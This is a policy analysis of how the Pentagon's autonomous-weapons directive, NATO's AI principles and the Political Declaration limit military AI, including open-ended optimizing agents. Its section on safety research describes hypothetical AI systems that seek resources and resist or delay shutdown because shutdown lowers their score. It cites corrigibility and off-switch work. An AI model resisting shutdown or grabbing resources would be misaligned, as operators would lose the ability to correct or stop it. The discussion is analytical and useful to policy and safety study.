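# Predictability and Bounded-Use Requirements in Military AI Policy

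## What are these policy texts, and what is an open-ended optimizing agent?

Armed forces write rules for the artificial intelligence they build or buy, and many of these rules are meant to limit each system to a known job. A bounded-use requirement obliges a military to state what a system is for and to use it only for that. A predictability requirement obliges the military to know beforehand what the system will do and how it will do it. Predictability differs from reliability, which is how consistently a system performs as required under stated conditions. For example, a route-planning program that gets a convoy to its destination on time in 99 trials out of 100 is reliable, but it is also unpredictable if nobody can tell beforehand which roads it will choose.

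The best-known limits of this kind on Western militaries are in three documents: a Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, principles that the NATO allies agreed in 2021, and a declaration that the United States opened to other governments in 2023. All three cover reliability, defined uses and the ability to switch a system off. AI safety researchers have long worried about systems that push some measure of success ever higher by whatever means they find. It is not obvious from the wording of the three texts whether they rule out such systems entirely or only certain uses of them.

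### Three texts of very different force

The strictest of these texts is DoD Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), an internal order of the Department of Defense. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, approved it, and it took effect on 25 January 2023. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), it replaced a version that Ashton Carter issued in November 2012, when he held the same post. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), the Pentagon's own account of the revision, reports that the core of the policy did not change. Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense took a similar view, saying that the text grew from 15 pages to 24 and gained ethical principles, a flowchart and a working group, but no major new limits on development. The directive applies to the military services, the combatant commands and every other body in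 the department, and it governs autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons from design through to use in the field.

A directive binds those people roughly as an employer's standing order binds staff. It is not a statute, an ally or an injured civilian cannot enforce it in court, and the department that wrote it can rewrite it. According to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 (NSPM-11) gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that. The update was still pending on 24 July, when Tan (2026) discussed it in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the 2023 text is still the latest version publicly known.

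NATO's six Principles of Responsible Use are part of the AI strategy that allied defence ministers adopted in October 2021. The alliance and its member states wrote the principles for themselves and commit to follow them in the AI applications they develop and consider for deployment, whether or not the application is a weapon. NATO calls the principles a "baseline for Allies" and says they do not change existing national and international obligations. They are a political commitment between governments, so an ally that ignored them would not breach a treaty by that alone, and the published strategy contains no procedure for complaint or penalty. The principles gain force only as NATO bodies and national ministries write them into their certification and testing rules.

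The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* is looser in form and wider in membership. The US State Department launched it in The Hague in February 2023 and issued the present wording that November. By the end of 2024, more than fifty governments had endorsed it, but Russia and China had not. The two-page text lists ten measures that states "should" take on military AI. Only the six pledges at the end set out what endorsing states "will" do, such as implementing the measures and releasing "appropriate information" about how they have done so. Each government decides what information is appropriate. The declaration is not a treaty and creates no body to monitor compliance.

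The US secretary of defense adopted five AI Ethical Principles by memorandum in February 2020, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. An outside panel, the Defense Innovation Board, had spent 15 months preparing recommendations (Stanley-Lockman 2021, *Responsible and Ethical Military AI*). The 2023 directive reprints all five principles. NATO's principles and the declaration repeat, almost word for word, the passages on explicit, well-defined uses and on deactivating systems that show unintended behaviour.

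### What autonomy means in a weapon

The clearest example is a warship's last defence against missiles. A subsonic missile skimming the waves may come into radar view about 25 kilometres away, and at 300 metres a second it covers that distance in about 83 seconds. Several may arrive together, and a crew that had to identify each one, agree to fire and then aim could easily run out of time. Navies therefore fit systems such as Phalanx, a radar-directed gun that can search, track and open fire by itself in automatic mode. A sailor decides when to switch that mode on and off, and the software selects the individual missile to fire at.

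The Department of Defense classes such a gun as an autonomous weapon system because, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". If the sailor had instead chosen one incoming missile on a screen and launched an interceptor to home in on it, the weapon would have been semi-autonomous, because a person would have selected the target. The directive exempts supervised defences of crewed ships, a familiar case, from the top-level approval that many other autonomous weapons need.

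Autonomy in this sense does not depend on artificial intelligence. A missile defence system can run on fixed rules about speed, height and heading, without machine learning. Software that analyses, plans or recommends but does not itself apply force is a decision-support system, not a weapon. A program that drafts a whole air campaign belongs in this category, though it may be far more sophisticated than the missile defence system.

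The Congressional Research Service notes that international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons. The Political Declaration treats autonomy as a spectrum and defines it as involving a system that operates without further human intervention after activation. Both this definition and the Pentagon's concern how much a person does once the machine is running. The machine's goal is a separate matter, and the ship's gun has about as limited a goal as a weapon can have.

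### The open-ended optimizing agent

An open-ended optimizing agent is an AI system that keeps acting to increase some measure of success, with no built-in point at which it has done enough and wide freedom in how it acts. "Intercept missiles approaching this ship for the next hour" and "reduce the enemy's fighting capacity" are both ordinary military aims, and commanders routinely give people orders like the second. But for a machine that ranks possible actions by their predicted effect on a score, the two orders differ in four ways.

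| Dimension | "Intercept missiles approaching this ship for the next hour" | "Reduce the enemy's fighting capacity" |
|---|---|---|
| Can the objective be satisfied? | Yes: once no missile is approaching, there is nothing left to shoot down | Hardly ever: capacity can nearly always fall further, and the enemy rebuilds it |
| Does the task end? | After sixty minutes | At no stated time or event |
| How free is the choice of means? | Aim, fire or hold fire | Anything within reach: strikes, jamming, deception, intrusion into networks |
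| How wide is the domain? | The air and sea around one ship | Forces, factories, transport, power supply, public morale |

Each row can be expressed in terms of the standard formal model of an agent. The agent chooses actions from a set *A*, over a period *T*, to maximize the expected value of a score *U*, and it predicts the results with a model of some part of the world, *S*. An objective can be satisfied if *U* has a maximum that the agent can reach. The task ends if *T* is finite. Freedom of means is the size and variety of *A*, and the domain is whatever *S* includes.

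All four are matters of degree, and a real system may be more open-ended in some than in others. A drone that photographs as many vehicles as it can until its fuel runs low has no ceiling on its score, but its flight ends and it can do little except fly and take pictures. Software that trims delivery times across a theatre of war has no end date and a fairly wide domain, but it may be permitted to change only the timetable. The label fits best when a system is open-ended in all four respects.

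A ceiling on the score protects less than one might expect. The philosopher Nick Bostrom explained why in *Superintelligence* (2014). A machine with the goal of making exactly one million paperclips can never be completely certain that it has counted correctly. If it maximizes the probability of success, another count always raises that probability slightly, and so do extra resources to count with. The ship has the same problem in principle. An agent that maximized the probability of no missile getting through in the next hour would gain a little from sinking every nearby vessel that might launch one. On a real ship, the narrowness of the other dimensions prevents this, because the gun's control software has no action that would reach a vessel over the horizon and no model of who might be aboard it, so the danger can't be judged from the wording of the objective alone.

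### Why open-ended objectives worry safety researchers

The first worry is damage to things the score leaves out. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that knocks over a vase while moving a box across a room, because nothing in its objective concerns the vase. The paper points out that an objective covering only part of a large environment amounts to indifference about the rest. Suppose one power station feeds both an enemy radar and a hospital. If the score counts only the radar, blacking out the district is as good as a precise strike, and better if it is cheaper. The designers can add a penalty for harm to hospitals, but they have to think of it first, and the list of such harms grows as the domain widens.

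Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) is the usual starting point for the argument that AI systems would seek resources. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more energy, material and computing power, so Omohundro expected capable goal-seeking systems to acquire them unless their designers took specific precautions. His example was an apparently harmless chess-playing robot. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom argued more generally that agents with very different final goals would tend to share certain intermediate ones, including gaining resources and staying in existence. For an agent built to reduce an enemy's capacity, the useful resources would include sensors, network access, munitions and authority over other units, and no amount of them would clearly be enough.

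The same reasoning leads the agent to resist being stopped. Suppose it expects to reduce an index of enemy strength by two points a week, and its operators plan to shut it down in ten weeks. Ten more weeks would be worth up to 20 points, so an action that takes little effort and delays the shutdown that long would outrank most of its military options. The agent doesn't need fear or a survival instinct to choose that action, because shutdown has a low score.

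Engineers could try to write a better score. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues looked for one under which an agent would accept shutdown when its operators pressed a button, without trying to block the button or get it pressed. None of the proposals they examined met all their conditions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues offered a partial solution in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). An agent that is unsure what its operators value, and that treats their attempt to switch it off as evidence of what they value, can have good reason to let them. That result depends on the agent's uncertainty, so it doesn't apply to an agent that takes "reduce the enemy's fighting capacity" as the complete and correct statement of its purpose.

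These arguments concern idealized agents, which predict consequences well and choose strictly by score. They do not apply to a Phalanx gun, whose software contains no model of its own off switch. They apply to a more capable system to the extent that it plans ahead, represents the people overseeing it and can take actions that affect them. Only evidence about the particular system can show how far it does. The arguments also explain why the same order is much safer when given to a colonel. She interprets "reduce the enemy's fighting capacity" in light of the law of war, her training and common sense that the order leaves unstated.

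### Limits on use and limits on objectives

There are two quite different ways to restrain the agent in this example. One is for a ministry to permit it to operate only against air-defence radars, in one province, until Friday, with an officer approving every strike. A system's *use envelope*, a term that none of the three texts uses, is the set of tasks, targets, places, times and conditions within which a military has approved it to operate. Restricting the envelope doesn't change the agent's objective. Inside it, the agent still maximizes its measure, and it treats the limits as obstacles if it considers them at all.

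Alternatively, the ministry could refuse to build an open-ended optimizing agent. It might require every military AI system to have a goal it can finish, or to choose only among means the designers have listed. Such a requirement limits what a system is built to pursue, and it applies wherever anyone uses the system.

Software can impose limits on use, just as human orders can. If engineers program a drone so that it cannot fire outside a set area, they limit its use, but its objective inside the area does not change. Neither limits on use nor limits on objectives make the other unnecessary. A homing missile has a finite aim but can kill many people if a crew fires it at the wrong ship. An open-ended planner might run for years inside a war-game simulator without hurting anyone.

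Limits on use and limits on objectives also fail in different ways. Commanders and approving officials are responsible for limits on use, which fail when someone extends the permitted bounds or when the agent finds a way to cause effects outside them that nobody thought to block. Limits on objectives are the designers' responsibility, and they fail if the goal is specified loosely or if training produces a system whose behaviour follows something other than the specified goal.

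On its face, the shared requirement of "explicit, well-defined uses" belongs to the first kind. "Suppressing enemy air defences in this province" is explicit and fairly well defined, but a contractor could meet it either with a weapon that attacks a fixed list of radar types or with an agent that does as much damage to the air-defence network as it can by any available method. The companion requirement, that a system fulfil its intended functions, comes closer to addressing the objective, because someone has to write down the function and an official could reject "as much as possible" as a description of it.

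## What limits does Directive 3000.09 place on a weapon's behaviour?

The January 2023 text of Directive 3000.09 does not ban any kind of weapon. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who oversaw the revision, told reporters on the day of its release that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role*. The directive sets conditions that every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon must meet, and it requires senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons twice. So an open-ended optimizing agent in charge of a weapon would be excluded only if it failed to meet one of the conditions or the officials refused to approve it.

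### The conditions in paragraph 1.2.a

Designers must build these weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not specify what level is appropriate or when the judgment must be made. A sailor who switches a Phalanx gun to automatic mode has already judged that the threat is real and that no friendly aircraft is in the way. This can satisfy the directive even though the sailor does not then choose which incoming missiles to fire at. A later clause places human judgment in the "planning and employment processes for the weapon", so a commander may exercise it well before the weapon fires.

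Testing, training and doctrine must also give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will function as anticipated in realistic conditions against adaptive adversaries. An adaptive adversary studies the weapon and responds, for example by setting out decoys or parking launchers beside a school. Good results against stationary targets on a test range are therefore not enough. However, designers have to consider only "realistic and practicable countermeasures".

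The words "as anticipated" imply that somebody has formed an expectation, but the directive does not specify how detailed that expectation must be. "The weapon will destroy radars in this area" is much easier to meet than an expectation that covers which radars, in what order and by what means. Horowitz argued in CSIS's *The State of DOD AI and Autonomy Policy* (2024), the transcript of a public interview, that the military has its own reasons to want predictable weapons: "A weapon system that isn't safe, that isn't predictable, doesn't work." This argument is persuasive for weapons that miss or break down, but less so for a weapon that succeeds in a way its owners had not considered, since a commander may welcome the result.

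The most concrete limits are on time and place. A weapon must complete engagements within a timeframe, a geographic area and other relevant constraints that match what its commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. Suppose a commander sends a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it, to search a 10-by-10-kilometre square for 40 minutes. If the vehicle it is following leaves the square, the munition must break off or ask the operator for input. If the enemy is jamming its radio, it can only break off. To stay within its limits, the munition also needs a clock and a reliable estimate of its own position, which an enemy can disrupt by jamming satellite navigation.

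Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon working group that drafted the original directive, writes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) that this clause means the department cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. Some boundary must exist, but the directive sets no maximum. The commander's intention determines both limits, so the area could be a whole sea and the timeframe several months.

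The boundaries also apply to "engagements", which the glossary does not define. An agent ordered to wear down an enemy's air defences could complete hundreds of short, local engagements, each within its limits, in a campaign that never ends. The limits on time and area cover two of the four ways a system can be open-ended. The other two, whether its objective can be satisfied and how freely it chooses its means, come under the clause only if a commander includes them among the "operational constraints".

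Paragraph 1.2.a also requires designers to protect the weapon against tampering and cyberattack to a degree that reflects the harm an unintended engagement could cause. The relevant personnel must be able to audit the weapon's technologies and data sources and get an explanation of them. The controls must make clear to trained operators which actions are theirs and which are the machine's, report the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

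### Three definitions that carry weight

A weapon must be robust enough "to minimize the probability and consequences of failures". The glossary defines a failure as an actual or perceived loss of intended functionality, or an inability to perform as intended or designed. The possible causes it lists include coding errors, human mistakes, jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield.

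The directive's glossary defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". Some qualification like this is hard to avoid in a rule about weapons, because a ship's gun that never fires can't hit an airliner by mistake but can't stop a missile either. The glossary gives no figure for an acceptable level. The under secretary of defense for research and engineering is responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. Without such a threshold, the approving officials decide what level is acceptable.

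An *unintended engagement* is the use of force against persons or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets. It includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. Because the definition depends on what people meant to attack, a weapon can cause an unintended engagement even when every component works. For example, if an agent destroys a power station to silence a radar, and its commander never meant the power station to be a target, the engagement is unintended even though the software did what its score rewarded.

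But the definition covers only the use of force. An agent that took over a civilian telephone network to locate radar crews might horrify its commander, but it would not have engaged anything in the directive's sense. The glossary explains "minimizing" failure entirely in terms of unintended engagements, so the duty to minimize failure does not clearly cover such unexpected behaviour.

Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, objects that the revision narrowed this definition. The 2012 version covered force "resulting in damage to" unintended persons or objects, while the 2023 version covers force "against" them. The organization is concerned about a weapon that strikes its proper target but also damages civilian infrastructure, leading to civilian harm. An unnamed Pentagon official replied at a briefing for civil society that the change was meant to broaden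 the definition to anything targeted by mistake.

Both sides are partly right. If the weapon fires a missile at an airliner and misses, that is an unintended engagement under the new wording, but it arguably was not under the old one, because the missile damaged nothing. Both versions include excessive collateral damage, so some of the harm that concerns Human Rights Watch still counts. The new wording leaves out incidental damage that operators did not intend but that stays within the legal and operational limits.

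The term *specific target group* helps separate semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons. A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and prioritize targets and decide when to fire, provided that an operator has selected the individual targets or the specific group. The 2012 text did not define "group". The 2023 glossary defines it as a discrete set, such as a particular formation of tanks, and excludes a general class or a particular model of tank. A missile that an operator sends against the six tanks at a certain crossroads is semi-autonomous. If the operator sends it to find and attack any tank of that model in the valley, it is autonomous. Scharre considers this the most significant clarification in the revision because it is central to what counts as an autonomous weapon, and he says the undefined term had caused considerable confusion.

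### How the senior review works

A military service that proposes a weapon must first decide whether the weapon needs the review. It can consult the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, whose members come from the Pentagon's policy, acquisition, research, legal, AI and testing offices and from the Joint Staff. If the service decides that the weapon is exempt, Pentagon acquisition rules should require it to document that decision. Scharre likens this requirement to adding a box to a form. Before 2023, the acquisition process did not require programmes to consider whether they needed the review.

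A weapon that is not exempt must go through a review that Horowitz called "a huge bureaucratic lift". The service sends a request to the under secretary of defense for policy, and the working group assembles the papers but does not decide. Three officials must approve the weapon before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest-ranking officer in the US armed forces. Before fielding, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. The service may not develop or field the weapon without these approvals unless the deputy secretary waives the review for urgent military need.

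Formal development starts once engineers have matured the technology and completed a preliminary design, or at a set acquisition milestone for the largest programmes. Fielding means making the weapon available for operational use and does not include tests, exercises or experiments. A laboratory could therefore build and test an open-ended agent for controlling weapons before the first review was due.

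The officials verify different things at the two points.

| Matter | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | A design that lets commanders and operators exercise it | Demonstrated capabilities, doctrine and training for exercising it with care and within the law |
| Time, area and other constraints | A design that keeps engagements within them, or else terminates or gets operator input | No separate item |
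| Risks to non-targets | A design and concept of employment that account for them | No separate item |
| Failures | A design that minimizes their probability and consequences | Working safety and security measures, and monitoring for changes in environment, data and use |
| Testing | Plans for tests under realistic conditions | Assessment under realistic conditions, and proof that engineers can reprogram the system quickly to correct unintended behaviour |
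| Operators' understanding | No separate item | Adequate training, clear controls, and procedures for activation and deactivation |
| AI Ethical Principles | Plans for consistency with them | Consistent deployment and use |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

The limits on time and area appear only in the first list, which applies while the weapon is still a design. At the second review, officials have to rely on the test results and the general conditions of paragraph 1.2.a.

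Neither list covers the software's objective. The closest item is the one on non-targets, which mentions the weapon's "target selection and engagement logic". An official could use this item to find out what score the software maximizes and refuse a weapon with a dangerous one, but the directive does not require this check. Scharre welcomes the new item because the main worry about such weapons is that they will attack something other than the intended target.

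Four categories of weapon do not need senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode.
- Autonomous weapons that an operator supervises and that attack only materiel (equipment, not people), when they defend bases or crewed platforms locally against sudden or massed attacks.
- Supervised autonomous weapons that attack materiel to defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels on operations.
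- Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as some kinds of jamming.

Supervision means an operator can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, even if the weapon has malfunctioned. Exempt weapons must still satisfy paragraph 1.2.a, pass their tests and undergo legal review. An autonomous weapon that selects people as targets fits none of the four exempt categories, so it needs senior approval, but the directive does not forbid it.

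The exemptions depend on the kind of target, the kind of force, the mission and the degree of supervision, but not on how open-ended the weapon's objective is. An agent that jammed as many enemy radars as it could, in whatever way it found most effective, might qualify under the fourth category, in which case the senior officials would not review it.

A modified version of an approved weapon needs both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so substantially that the approval no longer covers it. If officials approve a weapon for use against patrol boats on the open ocean, adapting it to attack trucks would change its targets, and moving it into a crowded harbour would change its environment. The directive gives no measure of "substantially", so it is harder to judge a neural network that engineers retrain every month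 on new images. A service can also reduce the number of later reviews by obtaining a broadly worded approval at the start.

Separately from the senior review, the directive requires commanders to use these weapons in a manner consistent with their design, testing, certification, operator training and approval. This is the directive's clearest case of making limits on use binding on people in the field, and it also covers weapons exempt from that review.

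### The five AI Ethical Principles

Paragraph 1.2.f requires AI capabilities in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be consistent with five principles. A missile defence gun that runs on fixed rules, with no AI, would be subject to paragraph 1.2.a but not to these principles. The glossary does not define AI, so someone in each programme has to decide which capabilities count as AI.

Under *Responsible*, the department's personnel must exercise appropriate judgment and care, and they remain responsible for the development and use of AI. *Equitable* commits the department to "deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias". *Traceable* requires that the relevant personnel have an appropriate understanding of the technology and how it was developed, with auditable methods, data sources and documentation. These three principles mostly concern people's conduct and knowledge, while *Reliable*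 and *Governable* set the limits on what the AI itself may do.

Under the *Reliable* principle, AI capabilities "will have explicit, well-defined uses", and the department will test their safety, security and effectiveness "within those defined uses across their entire life cycles". Officials therefore have to write down the uses first, because the uses determine what the testers examine. For a program that sorts images into tanks and trucks, testing within the defined use covers nearly everything the program can do. But an agent with a wide choice of actions may, while performing its defined use, take a step that affects people or systems far outside that use, and the principle does not clearly require anyone to have tested for such a step.

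The *Governable* principle requires engineers to design AI capabilities that fulfil their intended functions and have "the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences". It also requires the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior".

The sentence leaves open who or what must detect unwanted effects. If the weapon's own software does this, a system with a badly chosen objective also judges which of its effects are unwanted, and may find none. If a person does it, they have to be watching and notice in time. Deactivation applies to systems that have already shown unintended behaviour, so it could come too late to prevent the first mistaken strike.

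An agent that blocked its own shutdown would plainly breach the *Governable* principle, because nobody could then deactivate it. The principle therefore covers the concern that safety researchers have about open-ended objectives, but it does not prescribe a design that would prevent such resistance. The directive gives the Pentagon's research and AI offices the job of turning the five principles into "concrete, testable requirements", so the principles are not themselves a test that a weapon could pass or fail.

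### What changed between 2012 and 2023

*DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* attributes the revision to a decade of change in the department and the world, and to internal rules that require periodic updates. At CSIS, Horowitz described the revision as mostly a matter of good governance, because outsiders suspected the Pentagon of "building killer robots in the basement" while some people inside believed that the directive prohibited autonomous weapons. *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* (Kahn, 2023) describes the same confusion. Human Rights Watch had called the 2012 text a moratorium, and some Pentagon leaders had treated its review as a barrier to building such weapons at all.

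Clarification was not the only result. Compared with the Department of Defense's 2012 text, the revision tightened some limits and loosened others.

| Point | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| What testing and training must do | "Ensure" that weapons meet the conditions | "Provide sufficient confidence" that they do |
| Limits on engagements | Timeframe | Timeframe, geographic area and other constraints |
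| Exempt defence of crewed bases and platforms | Static or onboard defence | Also networked defence, with the weapon elsewhere |
| Supervised defence of uncrewed vehicles | Senior review | Exempt, if the targets are materiel |
| Changes to an approved weapon | No list of changes that require a new review | Five kinds of change that can require one |
| AI | No specific requirements | Five principles and AI-specific testing |

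Scharre considers "sufficient confidence" a softer requirement than "ensure", and Human Rights Watch agrees. No test programme can ensure how a weapon will behave in every battle, so the new wording may simply be more accurate. It also gives officials more room to approve a weapon they still have doubts about. The older reading persists in public debate. In a June 2026 letter quoted in DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), Senator Ruben Gallego described the directive's procedures as ones that "ensure" weapons function as expected and intended.

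The wider exemptions most clearly loosen the directive's limits. Scharre points out that under the old text, people close to an exempt weapon could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. A networked weapon may be many kilometres from its supervisor, who depends on a communications link to stop it. Scharre also notes that the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is not restricted to local defence against sudden or massed attacks.

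The 2023 version also dropped a rule about lost communications. The 2012 text prohibited a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform from starting to choose its own targets when it lost contact with its operator. The deletion probably matters less than it seems, because a weapon designed to choose targets in that situation has an autonomous mode, and the 2023 exemption for semi-autonomous weapons covers only those without one.

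Another deletion, of the phrase "loss of control", bears more directly on AI agents. The 2012 text warned of failures that could lead to unintended engagements or to loss of control. Its main policy paragraph specified loss of control "to unauthorized parties", such as hackers, but its checklist for senior review referred only to "loss of control of the system". The 2023 text refers instead to unauthorized parties interfering with the system's operation.

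The shorter phrase may have been shorthand, but read literally, it covered a weapon that its own operators could no longer restrain, even without an intruder. Officials who faced such a weapon today would have to rely on the deactivation requirements or wait until it used force against an unintended target.

### Is "appropriate" judgment weaker than human control?

The revision kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". Scharre calls the phrase a centrepiece of the US position in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons and writes that changing it would have been very significant. Human Rights Watch objects that the directive does not explain what level is appropriate or state who decides.

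The organization would prefer a requirement of "meaningful human control", the more common term in international discussions. In its view, control includes both the mental act of judging and the physical act of preventing a weapon from doing harm. A commander who judged carefully before launch but could not intervene afterwards might satisfy a requirement of judgment, though it is doubtful that they would have control.

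The Pentagon official at the civil-society briefing said the department had removed the word "control" from other parts of the directive "for technical accuracy". The word had also raised questions about its meaning and how it differed from judgment. The official thought it cleaner to focus on the continuing requirement for appropriate human judgment. This explains the drafting but doesn't answer the complaints, since "appropriate" is no more precise than "control".

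The practical argument for the flexible wording is that one fixed level of human involvement would not suit both missile defence and a strike on a building in a city. A rule that required a person to approve every shot would forbid the automatic missile defences that navies already use, whereas the strike allows more time and calls for more thought. But the directive could be flexible and still set a minimum, and it sets none. As minimums, Human Rights Watch proposes banning weapons that select and engage targets without meaningful human control, and banning autonomous weapons that target people.

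The phrase "human in the loop" has added to the confusion. It usually means that a person must approve each attack, but CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* notes that it never appeared in Pentagon policy. Yet in June 2026 a Pentagon official told journalists that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", as NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports. That may be an accurate description of current practice, but the 2023 directive does not require the practice, and a service could depart from it by obtaining senior approval or using an exemption.

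The timing of human judgment matters a great deal for an open-ended agent, because the commander who turns it on can judge only those of its many possible methods that come to mind. With a missile defence gun, the commander knows nearly everything it can do, so one decision at the start can cover all that follows. Human Rights Watch's version would require some power over the agent after it is turned on, while the directive lets officials decide whether the initial judgment was enough.

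## What do NATO's principles and the Political Declaration require?

Directive 3000.09 applies only to U.S. weapons. NATO's Principles of Responsible Use and the Political Declaration apply to any AI that a military uses, including systems for selecting targets or processing payroll. Both are much shorter than the directive, and neither creates a procedure like the Pentagon's senior review.

### Reliability and Governability in NATO's principles

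Four of NATO's six principles mostly concern the people who build and use AI. *Lawfulness* requires allies to follow national and international law, including humanitarian and human rights law where they apply. *Responsibility and Accountability* calls for appropriate judgment and care, and for clear human responsibility. *Explainability and Traceability* requires AI to be "appropriately understandable and transparent", with ways for NATO or individual allies to verify and validate it. *Bias Mitigation* commits allies to proactive steps against unintended bias.

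Under *Reliability*, AI applications "will have explicit, well-defined use cases". Allies must test each application's safety, security and robustness within those use cases across its whole life cycle, including through any certification procedures that NATO or the ally has established. In software engineering, a use case describes who uses a program and for what, such as "a naval analyst uses it to find warships in satellite images of ports". From this description, testers know which images to collect and which mistakes to count. If the analyst starts using the program on images of the open sea, she is working outside the use case, and the navy has no test results to support that use.

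NATO also connects Reliability with protection against sabotage. Hostile states or groups may try to exploit flaws in allied AI, so the allies agreed that they should develop security certification, including threat analysis and stress-test audits.

*Governability* requires allies to develop and use AI applications "according to their intended functions". Each application must also allow for appropriate human-machine interaction, "the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences", and steps such as disengagement or deactivation when the system shows unintended behaviour. Deactivating a system means shutting it down, whereas disengaging it usually means taking it off a task while it stays on, as when a pilot disengages the autopilot and flies by hand.

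Neither principle directly limits what a system tries to achieve, since a ministry could write down an open-ended function such as "keep the enemy's supplies from reaching the front". The requirement about unintended consequences is harder for such a system to meet. An agent that can delay a supply train in many ways could also do many things nobody intended, and its engineers would struggle to show that it could detect and avoid them all.

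The strategy adds one safeguard, a promise that before deployment NATO "will conduct appropriate risk and/or impact assessments". This commits the alliance's own bodies but doesn't mention the national forces, which own nearly all the weapons.

### Autonomous systems and the Review Board

The public summary of NATO's 2022 Autonomy Implementation Plan applies all six principles to "AI-enabled autonomous systems". A missile-defence gun that runs on fixed rules therefore falls outside them, just as it falls outside the Pentagon's AI principles. The summary sets no limits of its own on how long or how far an autonomous system may operate, or against which targets. It doesn't define such a system either, because a shared understanding of the term was among the outcomes NATO still hoped to reach. On lethal autonomous weapons, NATO promised to align with guiding principles that the parties to a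 UN convention on conventional weapons endorsed in 2019. Those principles affirm that humanitarian law applies fully to all weapons.

The plan's goal of letting allies deploy "systems of systems" together makes use cases harder to apply. In such a system, a Norwegian sensor drone, a Dutch planning program and a Polish loitering munition might share data and tasks. Each ally may have written a use case for its own part and tested the part within it, but the combination could still behave in a way that nobody tested unless somebody writes a use case for the whole.

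The Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board is responsible for making the principles usable. Allied defence ministers decided to create it at their meeting in Brussels on 12 and 13 October 2022, according to CADE's *NATO establishes review board to govern responsible use of AI*. Each ally nominates one member, who may come from government, a university, a company or civil society. The board writes toolkits, guides NATO's own bodies and gives allies a forum to compare practices.

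The board has little authority, and its published functions include no power to stop a project. Within NATO's own bodies, AI project leaders periodically assess their own adherence to the principles. Each ally decides whether its national forces will use the toolkits, which NATO offers "on a voluntary basis". The board must also avoid creating "unnecessary barriers" to the rapid adoption of AI.

The board's most important promised product was a certification standard for responsible AI. The board began work on it on 7 February 2023, and NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023) gave the end of that year as the completion date. The board planned a process standard, which covers how a team works rather than how well its product performs. An AI team could therefore pass by showing that it had written down a use case and assessed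 the risks, even if the use case was very broad.

NATO does not appear to have published the standard. Slides that NATO presented in March 2024 list the alliance's milestones in new technology since 2021, including the board and the autonomy plan, but no certification standard. The revised 2024 AI strategy still treats a recommendation on certification as future work. An internal version of the standard may exist. NATO's bodies have to comply with the standard once the board issues it. For now, the "established" certification procedures mentioned under Reliability are presumably each ally's own.

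### Does a general-purpose model have a use case?

In the revised strategy, NATO distinguishes narrow AI, which developers design for specific tasks, from frontier and foundation models, which are "multi-purpose and capable of performing complex tasks". Companies train foundation models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, on very broad data and then adapt them to many jobs. NATO considers it vital to use the new technologies as soon as possible where they apply, but it calls the safety concerns significant, particularly for military use. The strategy repeats the names of the six principles without rewording any of them, and it does not explain what a well-defined use case would be for a model that can write code, translate intercepted messages and draft orders.

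The easiest answer is that the principles apply to "applications", and an application may be much narrower than the model inside it. Suppose an air force builds a tool that turns mechanics' reports on one type of engine into half-page summaries. The model could do many other tasks, but the tool gives it only engine reports and returns only text to a mechanic. Testers can compare 500 summaries with the originals and count the omissions. The requirement for a "well-defined use case" works about as well for this tool as it did for older software.

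It works less well for an assistant that any staff officer can ask for anything. A ministry might write the use case as "helping staff with office work", which is explicit but gives testers little idea of which requests to try. In *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a commentary on the declaration's equivalent clause, Steene and Jenks (2023) write that the less well-defined the use case, the greater the chance of unintended functions or outcomes. Shawn Steene is a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons who helped develop the declaration, and Chris Jenks advises the US Army on the law of war.

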